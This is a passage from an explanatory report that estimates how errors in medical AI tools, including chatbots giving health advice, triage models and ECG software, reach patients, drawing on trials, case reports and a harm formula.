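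## Estimating harm to users without medical training

The radiologists in those experiments looked at the same scans as the software, but a chatbot asked about a headache has only the user's description of it. A poor description can therefore cause an error that would never appear in a test of the model on complete cases.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured what happens when ordinary people describe a medical problem to an LLM. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, received one or two of ten written scenarios about everyday illness. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

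The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

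| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

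Users' failure to catch the models' errors can't explain why they did worse than the models alone, because people who copy every answer are wrong exactly as often as the model. The models alone chose the wrong course of action in 43.7% of cases, while participants using them did so in more than 55.8%. When identifying medical conditions, the models alone were wrong in 5.1% of cases and participants using them in more than 65.5%.

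### Where the right answers were lost

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of 68.6%. For every 100 scenarios, the models would have named a relevant condition in about 95 if given the full text, but named one in only about 69 when a participant described the scenario. Fewer than 35 in 100 participants then put a relevant condition in their final answer. Participants therefore used a relevant condition at most about half the time the model mentioned one, and probably less, since some of them will have thought of it themselves.

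The harm formula needs two changes to cover this. The error probability now depends on the user, so it becomes e_g(x), and a new term, r_g(x), is the share of correct answers that users fail to take up. If users who catch an error go on to decide correctly, the rate of wrong decisions is:

W_g = Σ_x p_g(x) · [e_g(x) · (1 − c_g(x)) + (1 − e_g(x)) · r_g(x)]

For conditions in the Oxford trial, e_g, the share of conversations that lacked the right answer, averaged about 31%. If none of those users reached the right answer anyway, then r_g, the share of users who went wrong even though the conversation contained it, must be about 50%. The total is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.50, or roughly 66% wrong. A test of the models alone would have put the error rate at 5% and would not have measured r_g. The second term counts towards net harm only if the user would have done better alone.

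### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

When a user leaves out a relevant fact, an answer that is reasonable given the message can still be wrong for that user. If a woman who takes digoxin writes that she feels sick and doesn't mention her tablets, a stomach bug is a reasonable guess. An evaluator who sees only the conversation might mark that answer correct, but one who knows about the tablets would not.

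The models also misinterpreted what participants told them. Two answers focused on a term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two other conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although all participants lived in the UK.

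Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Bean describes two users whose advice differed in this way. Only the one sent to hospital had written "the worst headache I've ever had", but a doctor would have asked how bad the headache was.

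Even when the models suggested the right condition, they usually suggested wrong ones too. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes the same problem with recommendations, which often mixed good advice with bad. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

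Some laypeople caught errors. A few steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one held back a symptom to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common these behaviors were.

The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness. They had the symptoms written out for them, along with some irrelevant details, whereas real patients have to notice their own. But real patients have more reason to read the answer carefully. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so the trial's percentages may be too high or too low for real patients.

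### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark, covering the conditions in their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with its users' score, once for conditions and once for courses of action. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons and largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam and its users scored below 20%.

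Noise may partly explain the lack of correlation, because the benchmark had only six questions about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, but noise can't account for a gap of more than 60 points.

Having a second model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to behave like someone with no medical knowledge, and let it consult the three chatbots in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action at a similar rate, 56.3%, so a developer relying on the simulation would have concluded that talking to a patient did not make the advice worse.

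The simulation was also bad at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients were 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real participants were only about 2 to 3 points better. How well simulated patients did at identifying conditions had no relationship to how well real participants did. Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. One likely reason is that GPT-4o writes clearer messages than most people and can't really forget the medicine it knows.

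### The Mount Sinai triage test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used no participants. The team, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for health questions in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion of the symptoms. The chatbot had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

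ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the physicians' reference answer. The 64 responses came from two scenarios. It under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. In a separate check with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it did not under-triage the emergency in any of 128 responses.

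Pooling all six emergencies would bring the rate down to 17%. Neither rate can be applied directly to actual use, because people may bring the chatbot a different mix of emergencies. The chatbot also overestimated urgency. It sent 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, though never to an emergency department. Those errors waste time and money but seldom injure anyone.

A test like this can show effects that a trial with real users would probably miss, because the researchers control every word of the message. In borderline cases, a remark such as a friend's reassurance raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of the answers stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. More worryingly, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses to a message from a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of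 the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Two real users would be unlikely to send messages that differed only in this way.

Because the test had no users, the researchers can't say what would happen after someone read the chatbot's advice. A man with asthma who reads that he should see a doctor within 48 hours may wait, or he may get worse within the hour and call an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient, since real patients leave out symptoms. The Oxford conversations support that. But real patients can also answer questions, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

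### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI told KIOS that the triage study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. It also said the Oxford trial used an older version and that it had since corrected some of the problems.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the artificial format mattered. They gave the Mount Sinai cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changed how the patient asked and how the model had to answer. These are the results for the same two emergencies, each with and without test results:

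| Patient's message | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format, with a letter from A to D | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prose | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Ordinary prose | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 20.8% |

The rate triples between the first and third rows, which supports OpenAI's point that 52% is not a stable property of chatbots. But the most realistic of the four formats gave the highest rate, which counts against the idea that ordinary use is safer. Whether a format raises or lowers the rate may also depend on the case. In an earlier experiment with their own version of the asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely.

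The 50% figure also understates the quality of the prose answers to these emergencies. The models typically advised the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results to check her glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The scorers had to classify this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed one such answer, and one about asthma, considered both safe. Their safety in practice depends on whether the patient owns a meter, uses it and understands the reading, which a study without patients can't measure.

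OpenAI's second objection is harder to assess. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, which might elicit some of the symptoms people leave out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found at least one direct question to the patient in 37% of prose answers, with rates from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

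Better questions would address only one of the two losses. Suppose a new model got every symptom out of its users and mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users still accepted the suggestion only half the time. About 48% of them would then name a relevant condition, roughly the same share as in the control group, which had no chatbot. Newer models may also explain their suggestions better, so that people accept more of them. Still, the physicians in the NOHARM study left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4, a much later model than any in the Oxford trial.

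A GP who worked on the trial argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Recent models do still make triage errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. But this benchmark didn't involve users either, and the Oxford trial is good evidence that such scores don't predict what users will do. Settling OpenAI's objection would require the same kind of trial with current models.

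### The bromide case

In 2025, doctors published the case of a man who developed bromism, a serious poisoning caused by too much bromide, after using ChatGPT. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the 60-year-old arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon developed hallucinations. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes the case report as saying that, after consulting the chatbot, he had replaced the sodium chloride in his diet with sodium bromide from the internet for three months.

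In the digoxin example, the nurse who had to fetch ten tablets stopped the junior doctor's mistake. Nothing in the accounts of this case suggests that anyone could have done the same. The man needed no prescription, so no pharmacist looked at what he was taking. He repeated the error every day, and professionals became involved only after he was ill.

This one poisoning shows that harm can happen this way, but not how often. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many people asked ChatGPT about replacing salt, how many of them got a dangerous answer and how many acted on it. The 40 million people who, according to OpenAI, ask ChatGPT about health every day are the wrong denominator, because hardly any of them are asking about salt. Published cases also can't be used to count injuries, because doctors publish them for being unusual, and someone with a milder reaction may never connect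 it with a chatbot.

The error itself is also uncertain because, as aggregoctt's *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* notes, the doctors never saw the man's chat logs. The chatbot may have told him to eat bromide, or mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose and he misunderstood. The first would be a commission error, and the second would be closer to the failures in the Oxford conversations.

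### What people would do without a chatbot

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. He told KIOS that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that people with limited access to care have a real need for them. If they are right, a count of bad outcomes among chatbot users overstates net harm.

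The Oxford trial tests only part of this argument. Its control group could search the web and read the NHS website, and did at least as well as the chatbot users. For people who would otherwise use those sources, the chatbots of 2024 offered no measurable benefit in choosing where to seek care. However, with 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five points. It also had no group that was denied all outside help, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

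An estimate of harm depends heavily on what users would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people with illnesses like those in the trial use a chatbot, and 43% choose the right course of action. If all of them would otherwise have searched the web with the same success, the net effect is zero. If 500 of them would have had no advice and chosen correctly only 30% of the time, the chatbot prevents about 65 wrong choices. But if another 100 would have phoned a pharmacist and chosen correctly 80% of the time, using the chatbot instead adds 37 wrong choices.

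The last group may grow as chatbots become easier to reach than a professional. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, recommends using a language model just before or after seeing a doctor, and discourages using one to decide whether you are having an emergency. That advice would keep the professional check, but it doesn't help someone who has no doctor to see.

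## Checking what changes the catch rate

The pharmacist who caught the digoxin overdose might miss the same error a year later, after the model has given her several hundred correct doses. She would know just as much about the drug but have less reason to look closely. Her catch rate also depends on how often the model is wrong, how busy she is and how the answer reaches her, so a hospital that measures it once can't assume it will stay the same.

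### Reliable systems and attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems. They concluded that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found complacency in experts as well as novices.

Paying less attention to a reliable system can be sensible. Suppose the pharmacist needs two minutes to check an answer and always finds the error if there is one. With a 6% error rate, she finds one error for about every 33 minutes of checking. At 3%, finding an error takes about 67 minutes, which leaves her less time for other work.

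People rely more on a tool after seeing it fail less often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

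Participants who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen should have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, so the actual bids changed much less than the tool's apparent value. But participants had to write their own prompts and may have expected a different failure rate. The experiment also measured only willingness to use the tool, since nobody had to find an error in its output.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

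The closest well-studied task is searching images for something that seldom appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe's group. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting one. Users of a language model could miss errors in both ways. One reader might skim past the wrong dose, and another might notice it but give the model the benefit of the doubt, as the junior doctor did.

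*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar pattern in radiologists. The study used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists had originally read these images during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Three other radiologists then read them as a set, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it.

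| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% |

The study radiologists didn't know what proportion of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised that it was high and became more willing to recall any woman. The comparison is also weakened because different people did the original readings, and two of the three study radiologists co-wrote the paper. A recall in a study has no consequences, whereas a screening radiologist knows that it will frighten a woman and take up a clinic appointment. The original readers had access to more information about each woman, but that should have helped them, so it probably doesn't explain why they found fewer cancers.

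Adding AI moved the study radiologists back towards ordinary screening. The researchers had set the software to flag healthy women about as rarely as an average screening radiologist does. With its advice, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women, but they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had missed without it. How many software errors radiologists catch can therefore depend on how cautious its makers or buyers set it to be.

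### When a better model brings no benefit

Suppose a developer halves a model's error rate from 6% to 3%, and users respond by checking less, so their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Before the change, uncaught errors occur in 6% × 40%, or 2.4%, of answers. Afterwards they occur in 3% × 80%, which is also 2.4%, so the reduced checking has cancelled the whole improvement.

If e and c are the old error and catch rates and e′ is the new error rate, the improvement disappears when the new catch rate, c′, falls to:

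c′ = 1 − (e / e′) × (1 − c)

When a model's error rate halves, users who caught 90% of errors lose the benefit if their catch rate falls to 80%. Users who caught 50% would lose it only if they stopped catching errors altogether, and users who caught fewer than that can't lose all of it. A fairly small lapse could therefore cancel the benefit for careful users, while careless users gain from a better model almost whatever they do.

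No study described so far shows the catch rate falling from 60% to 20% because a system became more reliable. Wolfe's figures suggest a much smaller effect. In 1,000 images, people would have missed 35 of 500 targets, 16 of 100, or three of ten, so total misses still fell as targets became rarer. Between those points, the miss rate rose by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4 each time the number of targets halved. It would have to double to cancel the benefit. If the same applied to the hypothetical model, halving its error rate would reduce uncaught errors from 2.4% to between 1.4% and 1.7%.

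An experiment with cancer-detection software suggests the same thing. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) gave different groups software that marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. People with the more accurate software missed fewer cancers overall. But images with a planted cancer differ from a model's written answers, and nobody in these experiments had months to get used to a tool.

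The catch rate could also fall that far without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose 30 of the model's 60 errors per 1,000 answers are obvious and the other 30 are subtle. Users catch all the obvious errors and six of the subtle ones, which is 36 of the 60, or 60%. If the developer then removes only the obvious errors, users catch six of the remaining 30, or 20%, and 24 errors get through, as before. A hospital therefore has to measure the catch rate again after each update.

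### Workload and time pressure

If complacency depends on competing tasks, users should miss more errors when they are busy. Lyell and colleagues found no such effect in their prescribing test. When the software failed to warn them, students missed the dangerous prescription in 79.2% of short scenarios, 79.3% of short scenarios with an interruption and 75.0% of long ones.

The test may have been too mild to settle the question. The interruption was a single dose calculation, which is much less demanding than having six patients waiting at four in the morning. The students were also already missing nearly four fifths of the prescriptions, so there was little room for extra work to make their performance worse.

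AI can also shorten the time people spend looking. In the Swedish study, the average time for two radiologists to read an exam fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 seconds with it. If a hospital uses the saved time to give each radiologist more exams, she can no longer spend the full 21 seconds on a difficult one. Neither study set deadlines, so we can't tell from them how much time pressure lowers a catch rate.

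### Loss of skill

Users may also become worse at the task itself if the software does much of it for them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after.

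The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been more rushed in the later period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies (with and without AI), up from 795. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in that period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either the loss of skill outweighed the help from the software, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

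Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, which might be easier to reverse. The size of the fall matters more to the catch rate than its cause. If unaided performance drops by a fifth and users defer as often as before, a catch rate of 60% becomes about 48%, and the rate of uncaught errors from a model with a 6% error rate rises from 2.4% to about 3.1%.

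### Learning from cases that contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians recruited online would notice a faulty AI system once they saw what happened to their patients. Each physician decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients, one at a time, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

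In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
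| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels changed both the physicians' decisions and their final beliefs. In the first experiment, physicians treated fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive, so about five more in every 30 failed to recover.

Physicians who followed the label also missed some of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and so saw what happened without the drug in only three. But too little evidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment physicians left about 19 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive untreated, saw most of them recover, and still gave the drug an average rating of 47.

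Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to a system that seemed to know more than they did about an unfamiliar disease. Real doctors can check a label against medical histories and their own knowledge. They also wait much longer to learn how patients fare, and often never find out. In the first experiment, the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

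### Changing when and how advice appears

Having users decide before they see the advice can raise the catch rate. Kunar had people with no mammography training search for cancers in images, a tenth of which contained one. They missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the software's marks than when the marks appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms.

The drawback is that people may search less carefully if they know help is coming. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow's group, which Kunar cites, people who expected to see the software's marks afterwards looked at less of the image on their first pass than people who had no software. In Kunar's experiment the benefit seems to have outweighed this drawback, but that might not hold for a radiologist with a long list of patients.

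Another approach is to hide the marks until the user asks for them. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports an experiment in which students looked for the letter T among similar shapes, and the software showed its result for a region only after they clicked on it. The software helped slightly when targets were rare, and its misses no longer affected the students. As Kunar points out, the researchers compared this setup with no software, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the marks is better than showing them at once.

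People also use advice less when it is hidden. When Kunar let participants choose whether to see the marks, they looked in only 34% of trials. They avoided most of the software's errors but also lost most of its help. Neither approach offers much to the patient at home, who asked the chatbot because she had no answer of her own.

The format of a model's answer can also affect how often users catch its errors. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases with model output in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because radiologists can compare each step with the scan, but a list of diagnoses gives them little to check.

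### Telling users how accurate the system is

Kunar and colleagues tested whether people use a system better when they know how often it is right. About 640 people without medical training searched 200 mammograms for 12 cancers. Some had no software. The rest had software that marked four, eight or ten of the cancers, and the researchers told half of this group what share of the cancers it would mark.

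Telling people how accurate the software was made no difference to how many cancers they missed. It increased false alarms among people using the two less accurate versions, but not among those using the most accurate one. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the information may have made people trust the software too much, but they also say that people told the accuracy was low may have used it too little.

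The second explanation fits the results better. People who knew that their software was poor did about as well as people with no software, which is what would happen if they ignored it. If people had trusted the software too much, the effect should have been largest among those who had just heard that it finds 83% of cancers, but their false alarms didn't change. If this is right, people had been benefiting from mediocre software and lost that benefit when they knew its accuracy.

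The 83% figure that the researchers gave people was also of limited use to anyone deciding about a particular image. Every version of the software marked 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms. Even in the most accurate version, only ten of the 58 marked images had the mark on a cancer, or about 17%, which is the figure someone looking at a mark needs to know.

Qazi and colleagues had a better result when they showed physicians accuracy information with the AI's advice to reduce the damage from planted errors. They posted the results in June 2026. As in their first trial, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six written cases, and all 72 physicians had AI training. The advice this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three language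 models from different families and shown with a coloured traffic light.

Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the score averages all six cases and the whole gain came from the three flawed ones, they gained about 15 points on those. The score measures the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so it can't be converted directly into a catch rate.

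This result is compatible with Kunar's, because the physicians received a traffic-light rating for each case as well as a general benchmark figure. Suppose a doctor has time to check 100 of a model's 1,000 answers, and 60 of the 1,000 are wrong. If she knows only that the model is 94% accurate, she has to choose answers at random and will find about six errors. If a warning light flags 100 answers that include 40 of the errors, she can find all 40. The trial had no group that saw only the benchmark figure, so the traffic-light ratings may have produced the entire gain. The two experiments also differed in their participants and tasks.

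The traffic light may work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for other language models to make the same ones, and their answers could often differ. Models trained on similar text may share many of their real mistakes, much as the student programmers did. If all three models repeated ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green, and the physician would have even less reason to check.

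## Tracing uncaught errors to patient harm

The nurse stopped the junior doctor's digoxin order because it called for ten tablets. If the ward had used liquid digoxin, she might have poured out the same dose without noticing anything strange. Whether an error the user misses injures someone depends on luck and on later checks.

In the harm formula, s_g(x) is the chance that an uncaught error injures someone. If n checks follow the user's decision, then:

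s = (1 − k₁) · (1 − k₂) · … · (1 − kₙ) · q

Here k₁ is the share of uncaught errors that the first later check stops, k₂ is the share of the remaining errors that the second check stops, and so on. The last factor, q, is the chance that an error injures the patient after passing every check.

Suppose a pharmacist stops half of a ward's uncaught errors, a nurse stops half of the rest, and one in four of those that reach a patient causes an injury. About six in every 100 uncaught errors then hurt someone. But the errors that get past the pharmacist are probably the less obvious ones. If the nurse stops only a fifth of them, the figure rises to ten in 100. A hospital therefore has to measure what share of the errors reaching each check are stopped there.

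### Drug errors in hospitals

The best early counts of how often errors turn into injuries come from Boston in the 1990s. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and Laird, 1995) covered 11 wards at two hospitals over six months. Nurse investigators read every patient's chart daily, and ward nurses and pharmacists reported problems. The team counted *adverse drug events* (injuries from a drug) and *potential adverse drug events* (errors that could have injured a patient but didn't, because someone intervened or the patient was lucky).

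For every 100 admissions, they estimated 6.5 adverse drug events, of which 1.8 were preventable. The rest were mostly side effects that nobody could have avoided. They also estimated 5.5 potential adverse drug events, which were errors that could have injured a patient but didn't. Preventable and potential events together come to 7.3 dangerous errors per 100 admissions, so about one dangerous error in four injured someone.

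A smaller study gives a much lower figure because it counted every kind of medication error. In *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995), pharmacists reported errors and nurses reviewed all the charts. According to MDedge's *Digital Prescribing Reduces Errors on Many Levels*, Bates later reported that the study found 530 errors in more than 10,000 medication orders. Five of the errors caused an injury, and another 35 could have. About half of the 530 were missing doses, most of which would have done little damage. About one in 100 of all the errors caused an injury, compared with one in eight of the 40 dangerous ones.

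The chance of injury per error therefore ranges from 1% to 25% in these two studies, largely because the researchers defined errors differently. A hospital that borrows one of these figures has to choose one that fits how it counted its own errors. The 1% figure is closer if its evaluators marked every departure from the guidelines as wrong, but the hospital should start from 12% to 25% if they marked only dangerous advice. These figures already account for the errors that pharmacists and nurses stopped, so the hospital shouldn't subtract those again.

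Whether an error is caught also depends on where it begins. Bates and colleagues found that staff intercepted 48% of errors made when a doctor ordered a drug, but none of those made when a nurse gave it, because nobody was left to check. In a companion paper on the same admissions, *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) credited nurses with 86% of the interceptions. Nurses caught a smaller share of all errors, because the 86% excludes errors that nobody caught.

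A patient at home is in the same position as a nurse at the bedside, so interception rates from a hospital ward are a poor guide to the patient's risk.

### Computer-misread electrocardiograms

Researchers rarely manage to trace an error from the machine's output to the patient's treatment. Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are an exception because the machine prints its diagnosis on the tracing, the doctor's reading goes into the patient's notes, and an expert can reread the tracing years later.

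In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) collected 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, in which the software had reported atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. They reread the ECGs and found that 442 (19%), from 382 patients, did not show it. They then went through those patients' medical records.

| What happened | Patients | Share of the 382 |
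|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation | 382 | 100% |
| The ordering physician did not correct it | 92 | 24% |
| The patient had unnecessary tests | 90 | 24% |
| The patient was left with a diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation | 43 | 11% |
| The patient was given an unnecessary heart-rhythm drug or anticoagulant | 39 | 10% |

Physicians caught 76% of the errors. The last figure in the table is a share of all 382 misread patients, so multiplying it by the 24% above it would count the physicians' catches twice. Of the 92 patients whose physician missed the error, 39, or 42%, received drugs they didn't need.

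The 43 lasting diagnoses may be the most persistent harm. Atrial fibrillation can be intermittent, so a later doctor who sees a normal ECG has no reason to doubt the diagnosis. By then it is also part of the patient's history, with nothing to indicate that it began as a computer interpretation.

Bogun and colleagues looked only at ECGs in which the software had reported atrial fibrillation, so the table covers commission errors but not omissions, where the software missed the condition.

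#### Hospital doctors and family doctors

Lindow, Kron and colleagues repeated the exercise in the 31 primary care centres of a Swedish region and included atrial flutter, a related rhythm (*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 2019). The software was wrong for 89 of 988 patients (9%). Its flutter reports were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 7% for fibrillation.

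The researchers found the family doctor's own reading in 77 of the 89 cases. The doctor had corrected the software in 41 of these (53%) and accepted its mistake in 36. Hospital doctors corrected a larger share of errors in Bogun's study, and a still larger share in a Korean study, *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), in which two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs. Lindow and colleagues give that study's correction rate as 85%.

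In nine of the Swedish cases, the family doctor asked a cardiologist, who got the rhythm right every time. Nine cases is a small sample, so the cardiologists' true catch rate could be as low as 66%. They also saw only tracings that a colleague had already doubted, and a colleague's doubt is a strong hint that something is wrong. If these nine are among the 41 corrections, the family doctors corrected only 32 of the other 68 errors on their own.

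The doctors in the Swedish study missed about twice as large a share of the software's errors as those in Bogun's study, but a smaller share of their patients received unnecessary drugs because their software made far fewer errors. Of every 1,000 patients whose ECG the software labelled as atrial fibrillation, 36 received unnecessary drugs in Bogun's study, while 12 started an anticoagulant they didn't need in the Swedish study. The error rates differed partly because Lindow and colleagues counted only each patient's first ECG, while Bogun's patients could have several and so had more chances of a misreading.

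Some errors were corrected even after treatment began. In Sweden, all patients who start anticoagulants are referred to a special clinic. Of the 12 patients who started one unnecessarily, five had the mistake corrected by that clinic or at another follow-up. Lindow and colleagues suggest that the clinic reread the ECG in every case. A skilled reader would then check the ECG of every patient who starts an anticoagulant.

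These studies measure gross harm, which includes harm from ECGs that the doctors would have misread without a computer. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai's group in which hospital residents read ECGs with and without the software's diagnosis. When the software was wrong, the residents were right 48% of the time with it and 57% without it, so they would have made most of those mistakes anyway. If the same holds in practice, removing the software would prevent only a minority of the wrong treatments, and would also remove the help residents got when it was right.

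### Mammography software in routine use

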